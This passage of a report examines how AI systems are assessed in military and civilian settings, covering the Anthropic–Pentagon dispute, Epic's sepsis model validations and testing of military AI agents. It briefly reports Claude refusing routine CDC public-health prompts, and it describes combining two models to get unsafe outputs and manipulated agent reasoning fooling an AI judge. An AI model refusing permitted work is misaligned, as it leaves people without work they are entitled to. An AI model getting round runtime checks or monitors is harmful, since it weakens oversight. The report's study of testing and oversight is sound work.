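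For anyone who analyses deployment environments, the most worrying detail in the case is that Michael's memo counted it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. Michael later explained that this referred to an executive's comment to a software vendor. The government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Developers have to ask how customers use their models, but other developers will probably ask less often if a question can help to get a company excluded.

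Seventeen former national security officials similarly argue, in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. The government's reasoning could also apply to ordinary software. The National Law Review points out that the government could now treat a supplier as a risk because the supplier can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

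### Where the contrast fails

Many organisations fit neither description, and some civilian systems have more in common with a targeting aid than with a triage assistant:

| Use | What it shares with military settings | What remains civilian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police facial recognition | Suspects who try to evade it, secrecy, and officers who may use force | Courts can examine an arrest afterwards |
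| Border surveillance | Smugglers who adapt, and affected people who cannot vote in the country | Human rights and asylum law apply in full |
| Power grid under attack by a state | A skilled enemy, and danger if the system stops | No harm to anyone is intended |
| Army payroll | Secrecy about some staff | Almost everything else |

EU legislators treated police and border control as civilian and put many of their AI uses on the AI Act's high-risk list. But they also allowed some military-style secrecy by having the authorities register these systems in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see. A civilian intelligence agency, by contrast, can fall outside the Act altogether, as military uses do, because the Act excludes national security.

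Feedback on an AI system can be as poor at a border as in a war. If surveillance towers push people onto a longer route through a desert, some may die there, and their deaths will not appear in the towers' error logs. An analyst who counted only missed crossings and false alarms would conclude that the system was working well.

Sofia and colleagues find that an energy or communications network under sustained attack is vulnerable to an enemy in similar ways to a military command system. Its operator should therefore plan, as militaries do, for an opponent who studies the defences. But the operator's engineers are civilians and may not have access to intelligence about who the opponent is.

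The same model can also serve both sectors, and limits written for one customer may not suit another. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A question about a dangerous disease may be routine for a public health agency even if it would be alarming from a stranger. Anthropic was able to work with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem because someone had told the company about it.

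Some military uses of AI resemble civil ones, because armed forces also run hospitals, hire clerks and pay salaries. If an army's fraud detection software wrongly stops a soldier's pay, the soldier's family can miss the rent, just as a civilian family can when its benefits are wrongly stopped. An analyst assessing the army's software will learn more from a benefits office's assessment of a similar system than from a military targeting manual.

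## Does the analysis prevent harm, and when does it expire?

There is little direct evidence that assessments prevent harm, although an army that learns from a benefits office's assessment is counting on them to do so. Researchers have mostly measured how many hazards a method finds on paper, which is easier.

### Do the methods find more hazards?

Several studies compare STPA, the method applied to the water plant, with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method in which analysts ask how each part of a system could fail. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students try STPA, FMEA and a third method on systems that included train doors and anti-lock brakes. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and FMEA to a collision avoidance system for cars. Both methods found nearly every type of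 hazard, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. That is a reason to use both where there is time, but neither study counted accidents once the systems were in use.

Analysts using the same method can disagree. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two teams in one British hospital trust use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the same antibiotics, and most of the failures on each team's list were missing from the other's.

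If two teams work separately, the overlap gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose that each team finds 40 hazards and 10 are on both lists. Team B has found a quarter of team A's hazards, so it has probably found about a quarter of all hazards:

estimated total: 40 ÷ 0.25 = 160

found by at least one team: 40 + 40 − 10 = 70

About 90 hazards are then on neither list. The estimate assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. Real teams tend to find the same obvious ones, so the true number missed is probably higher.

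No published study appears to compare harm from AI systems before and after their deployers adopted such methods. Such a study would be hard to do. Suppose each hospital has one serious accident with an AI tool every ten years, and good analysis halves the rate. In a year, 100 hospitals without the analysis would have about 10 accidents and 100 hospitals with it about 5, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Hospitals that adopt a careful method may also be more careful in other ways.

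### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

There is better evidence that checking a system in its new setting can uncover a serious problem. In 2018 the health software company Epic released a fairly simple statistical model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their main measure was the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the model got 0.63.

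Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays:

sepsis cases flagged: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843

correct alerts: 843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12 per cent

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

Part of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing records and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the onset. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians already recognised. Singh thought this definition was of little use to hospitals, though he did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong.

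The Michigan result therefore combines a new hospital with a new definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used one definition at four American health systems. The original model's score still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the setting clearly mattered.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. All four health systems did so. This table compares the versions across 227,091 hospital visits, with the alarm in each health system set to catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the study:

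| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7 to 14 per cent | 13 to 26 per cent |

Version 2 was better everywhere, but it still needed local checks. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's setting. Version 2 also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, this limit excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases from the study, so the alarm caught about 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of all cases there.

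The hospital group Mass General Brigham checked version 2 before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on local records and ran it silently, as Penda did in its shadow mode, for more than five months. Across 198,494 visits, it scored between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Even within a hospital, the score varied by setting. For predicting sepsis in the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care.

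A model can stay in use long after a study finds a weakness in it. More than 100 organisations were still running version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while 95 used version 2. Neither 2026 study measured whether version 2 saves lives. The case is good evidence that local analysis finds problems and that a vendor may fix some of them, but not that patients are better off as a result.

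### Why agents are harder to analyse

Unlike the sepsis model, which takes a known list of measurements and produces a number, an AI agent can choose what to read and what to do next. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting.

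The Department of War promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. It says that the agents will not select or strike targets by themselves, but it does not describe the tests. An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that the department already finds it hard to track how every agent performs (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

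Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask what such tests could establish. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. The result was eight assumptions in four groups, all of which agents weaken. The examples here are simplified from theirs:

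| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can upset it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into types and test a few of each | Two proposals to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which ships' sensors to query |
| Specifiability | The connected systems stay the same | An ally's system joins, with different rules on the use of force |
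| Stability | Repeated trials give similar results | Two staffs enter the same problem and get different plans |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent passes its own guesses to the next watch, mixed with real observations |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has new intelligence or misread its orders |
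| Composability | Parts that work alone will work together | The supply plan and the strike plan put the same troops in different places |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Proposals arrive faster than an officer can check them |

Suppose the brigade in the river valley replaces its recognition program, which always reads the drone video, with an agent that searches for rocket launchers. The agent has 12 sources, including road cameras and intercepted messages, and consults four different ones in turn. There are 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 11,880 possible sequences, and what the agent reads in the first source influences which one it opens next. The staff can list the sources in advance, but not what the agent will read in them.

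Tools make the list of possible actions open-ended in the same way. If the agent can also redirect drones, its choices partly determine what the next video shows. Memory causes a different problem, because an agent that concluded last week that a certain barn was empty may not look there again. A tester who starts with a blank memory will never see this, and since the software has not changed, no rule requires a new test.

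An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Testers connect evidence to claims in it, and Richard and colleagues find that this connection is the weak point. The brigade's test results may be accurate and its requirements sensible, but the results may not apply to an agent with a month of memories and two new data sources.

They acknowledge that they inferred these weaknesses from how agents work and did not test any agents in command posts. They also had no access to classified methods. Their findings are a good reason to distrust a broad claim that an agent is safe, but do not show how often agents will fail in practice.

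### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues would replace the broad claim with ten narrower ones. They leave out supervisability, which requires studies of the people who use a system.

| Group | Claim | A way to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifiability | The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Sample scenarios from a written description |
| Specifiability | Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine | Review every step the agent took |
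| Specifiability | Software checks dangerous actions against rules before they happen | Try to make the agent break the rules |
| Stability | Testers can distinguish a real change from normal variation | Repeat the same task many times |
| Stability | They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replay the task with one memory altered |
| Stability | Corrections reach everything that relied on the mistake, and in time | Plant a false fact, correct it and look for traces |
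| Composability | Evidence about single agents is confirmed for the whole team of agents | Test the team in different arrangements |
| Composability | Testers can observe what agents pass to each other | Garble some messages and watch the effects |
| Composability | They can trace a failure to its origin | Introduce known faults |
| Composability | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitor the team over time |

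Testing the whole team matters because components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time when using either model alone.

### Do the remedies work against an enemy?

One objection is that nobody can specify a battlefield in advance, because the enemy will try to make any specification wrong. This objection applies to some of the proposed remedies much more than to others.

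A **bounded mission envelope** is a written limit on the agent's role and the conditions in which the staff will trust it, similar to a car's operational design domain. Richard and colleagues concede that the comparison is imperfect, since road types and speeds are easier to specify than conditions on a contested battlefield. This objection is strong if the envelope describes the enemy, as in "launchers without netting", but weaker if it describes things the brigade controls. For example, the staff can limit the agent to suggesting where to look in one valley, using six named sources and no report older than 30 minutes. An enemy can still plant a false report in one of those sources, but cannot expand the agent's role.

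**Step-by-step review** helps testers find plans that reach a plausible answer through faulty steps. Because agents produce more steps than people can read, some testers use another AI model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They consider such judges better suited to exploration than to certification. In a war, a well-planned false report can also make every step look reasonable.

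**Constraints enforced while the system runs** hold up better when conditions change. A separate program sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any action that breaks a rule. The rule "No message to a firing unit without an officer's approval" works in snow, under jamming and against any decoy, because enforcing it requires no information about the battle. A rule against recommending schools as targets depends on identifying schools correctly, and at Minab a program that relied on the outdated database label would have let the recommendation through. The brigade should prefer rules about the agent's actions to rules that depend on facts about the world.

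Measuring normal variation gives the staff a baseline for judging later behaviour. Suppose the agent finds a hidden launcher in 90 of 100 identical trials, then misses 3 of the next 10. If the trials are independent, an unchanged agent would miss three or more about 7 per cent of the time, so the staff can't conclude much. Chance would be a very poor explanation for 30 misses in the next 100 trials.

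The staff could also keep a frozen copy of the agent they approved and give it a sample of the live inputs. If the two disagree, the working agent's memory may be causing errors. But a new decoy could fool both, so their agreement wouldn't show that the enemy's tactics had stayed the same. To check for that change, the brigade has to fly tests against its own decoys.

**Staged fielding** means giving a system more freedom as evidence comes in. Richard and colleagues mention it but don't develop it, though Mass General Brigham's silent trial shows what a first stage can look like. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes a military version, which began in April. For each task, the command asks whether an agent may do it alone or a person should check the work. In October its commander said that all the agents' work still had a human in the loop.

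An enemy may save its best trick until the agent has passed every stage. The stages therefore need a team that plays the enemy, and the command must be able to withdraw the agent's freedom quickly. High approval rates are a poor reason to promote an agent, because they rise both when its proposals improve and when tired officers stop reading them.

**Expiry dates and owners** deal with the uncertainty that remains. Each piece of evidence gets conditions under which it stops counting, and a named person becomes responsible for what happens then. The brigade's record for one claim might look like this:

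- Claim: the agent finds at least 90 per cent of launchers in snow.
- Evidence: 200 test flights in January.
- Expires: on 31 March, at the thaw, or when anyone sees a new kind of decoy, whichever comes first.
- Owner: the brigade's chief intelligence officer.
- Until renewed: analysts watch the full video and treat the agent's marks only as hints.

This remedy is based on the objection's own premise that the specification will eventually be wrong. Its weakness is that the brigade has to notice when that happens. The last line of the record matters most in combat, where the staff may still need the agent while they wait for new evidence. The owner also needs the authority to impose the restriction on a commander who would rather carry on.

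### Events that should trigger a new analysis

The Pentagon's assurance framework, set out by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, requires reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. It leaves each project to define the triggers and the frequency, and includes no data on whether systems under the framework cause less harm. For the invented cases, a list of triggers could look like this:

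| Event | Example | What to do again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | The supplier replaces the model behind the triage assistant | Run the hospital's past cases through it and update the hazard ratings |
| New user group | Temporary nurses take over the night shift | Watch a night shift and count how often they use the assistant for excluded patients |
| New data source | The chlorine adviser starts to read a second laboratory's results | Update the inventory and control diagram, then look for new unsafe advice |
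| New tool or permission | The benefits office lets its document assistant write to claimants | Repeat the threat model and ask whether the task needs this access |
| New place or season | The beet harvest fills the valley with lorries | Measure again how many of the recognition program's marks are correct |
| Change in the adversary | The enemy hides its launchers under new netting | Fly tests against the same netting |
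| New consequence of an output | A fraud flag now stops a household's rent payments as well | Repeat the impact assessment with the people affected |
| Incident or near miss | A summary contains another household's details | Find the cause and check every other hazard that shares it |
| Accumulated memory | The brigade's agent has run for a month without an update | Compare it with the frozen copy |
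| Nothing noticeable | Six months pass | Check the written assumptions against a day of real work |

A deployer can't repeat the whole analysis after every event, but if it records which assumptions each claim depends on, it can recheck only the claims an event affects. The new netting, for example, invalidates the brigade's figure for how many launchers the agent finds, but not the rule that an officer must approve messages to firing units. The staff then need a few test flights instead of a ten-week assessment. For routine updates, Richard and colleagues suggest approving a limited range of changes in advance, an approach they take from medical devices.

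A contract can require the supplier to announce model updates, and a manager knows when new staff start. But nobody announces a new decoy or a false memory, so the brigade may not notice one until the next review. If the brigade reviews its agent every 60 days and such a change is equally likely on any day, it will rely on outdated evidence for an average of 30 days before the review. Monthly reviews would cut this to 15 days, but an analyst who spots strange netting in the video can cut it to an hour if the brigade has told them whom to call.
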